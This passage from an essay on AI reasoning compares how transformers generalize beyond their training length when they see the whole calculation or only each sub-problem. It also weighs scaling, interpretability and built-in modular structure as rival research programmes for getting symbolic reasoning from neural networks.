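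Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, found such a sudden drop. They trained two copies of a six-layer transformer on nested expressions with single-digit answers. One copy always read the whole written-out calculation. The other opened a fresh context for each sub-problem, saw nothing else while solving it, and passed back only the answer. Their results, in per cent of correct final answers, depended on the length of the calculation relative to the upper limit in training:

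| Length relative to the training limit | Whole calculation visible | Only the sub-problem visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 6.2 | 95.7 |
| More than 5 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

If the first copy's error rate had stayed constant, it would still have scored about 99 per cent in the third row. On the longest calculations, it did no better than guessing among ten digits. The second copy did much better because a long calculation consists mostly of short sub-problems like those in training. Its scores fell only when some sub-problems became longer than any it had seen. But the experiment used the same library of functions throughout, so it did not test new operators.

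The full test would support different conclusions depending on how a system passed:

- **Hybrid:** The system does much better when it can write and run a program, and its remaining errors are mistakes in translating the problem. With typed expressions this result is nearly certain, because a short program can evaluate them. The informative version uses handwritten digits, or operators described in ordinary English.
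- **Integrated:** The error rate is the same in all four cells, with new tables and no outside program. Researchers can also find the result of a bracket inside the network, replace it with another digit, and get exactly the answer that the tables predict.
- **Purely neural:** The error rate is just as steady, but no edit of this kind has an orderly effect.

The last result would do the most damage to the idea that reasoning needs symbols, but it would also be the hardest to establish, because researchers might have looked in the wrong place. If an ordinary network passed and the edits worked, training would have produced an integrated system. That would support the view that the task needs symbolic structure, but count against the view that engineers need a unified theory before they can build such a system.

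### What the rival programmes predict

The main alternative to building a unified model is to train larger networks on more data and give them tools. Learning theory explains why this works so well on familiar kinds of problem. Suppose that a learner picks the shortest rule that fits all n of its training examples, and that the rule takes k bits to describe. Then, with probability 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most

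(k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit on the error rate is 0.70 per cent. Letting the learner choose from a million times as many rules adds about 20 bits and raises the limit to 0.71 per cent. Not having the right structure built in therefore barely raises the limit for a general network.

The guarantee no longer holds when the new problems are of a different kind. Yang and colleagues give the example of strings with some 0s followed by equally many 1s. Among strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify, and a list of these two may be shorter than the general rule. A learner that prefers short descriptions will then choose the list and reject 000111. Supporters of scaling can answer that longer and more varied examples would make the list longer than the rule. Li and Webb's small networks behaved this way, developing variables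 once the training vocabulary was large enough. Supporters of scaling thus predict that the sudden drop will disappear as models and data grow, and that tools can compensate until then. Sun's expectation that richer models will need less explicit reasoning fits this view.

In a second programme, engineers train whatever works and researchers try to explain it afterwards. Griffiths and colleagues propose four lines of work: tasks that better reveal symbolic thinking, study of networks' internal mechanisms, training on the kind of experience a child has, and networks designed as models of human thought. They want comparisons to cover errors, reaction times and what people can put into words, as well as accuracy. If this programme is right, networks that pass hard tests of structure will contain symbolic representations that researchers can find and edit. Willkomm and colleagues would want more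 than this. Their strongest grade of evidence, which they did not attempt to obtain, is an explicit grammar that researchers recover from a network's internal computations and that predicts its answers.

Of the three programmes, only this one aims directly at the requirements about training and brains, and it is far from meeting either. McCoy and colleagues leave open how symbolic structure arises during training. They are hopeful about brains because LLMs' vectors predict brain responses fairly well and tensor products match LLMs' vectors. But the two kinds of study used different sentences, and the part of an LLM's vectors that predicts brain activity may not be the part that tensor products capture, so tensor products may not predict brain responses well.

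The third programme builds structure into the network, which should let it learn from fewer examples and remain reliable beyond its training range. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) reports that, on controlled tasks, a network made of modules can learn from a constant number of examples even when the inputs are very complex, provided that its modules match the parts of the task. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a transformer that can take more thinking steps on harder problems. After training on logical expressions up to eight levels deep, it was right more than 90 per cent of the time at 14 levels. The programme's weak point is that someone has to know the structure of the task to match the modules to it, and Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can make a system worse.

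In practice the programmes overlap. Yang and colleagues point out that current LLM systems often use separate contexts for sub-problems, so developers who rely on scale already add structure through the software around the model.

The programmes disagree most clearly about what happens as networks grow. Researchers could train matched pairs of networks, one with built-in structure and one without, at many sizes and on increasingly varied data, and compare their errors per operation outside the training range. If the gap closed, built-in structure would only have saved some data and computing, whereas a lasting gap would mean that structure does something scale cannot. When Willkomm and colleagues made an unstructured network four times wider, its accuracy on new strings rose from 22.1 to 93.4 per cent, but doubling the width after that added only 2.1 points. This suggests that the remaining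 errors were not due to size, though the training problems stayed equally narrow throughout. The experiment with separate contexts kept the size at six layers, so it does not show whether a much larger network reading the whole calculation would have caught up.
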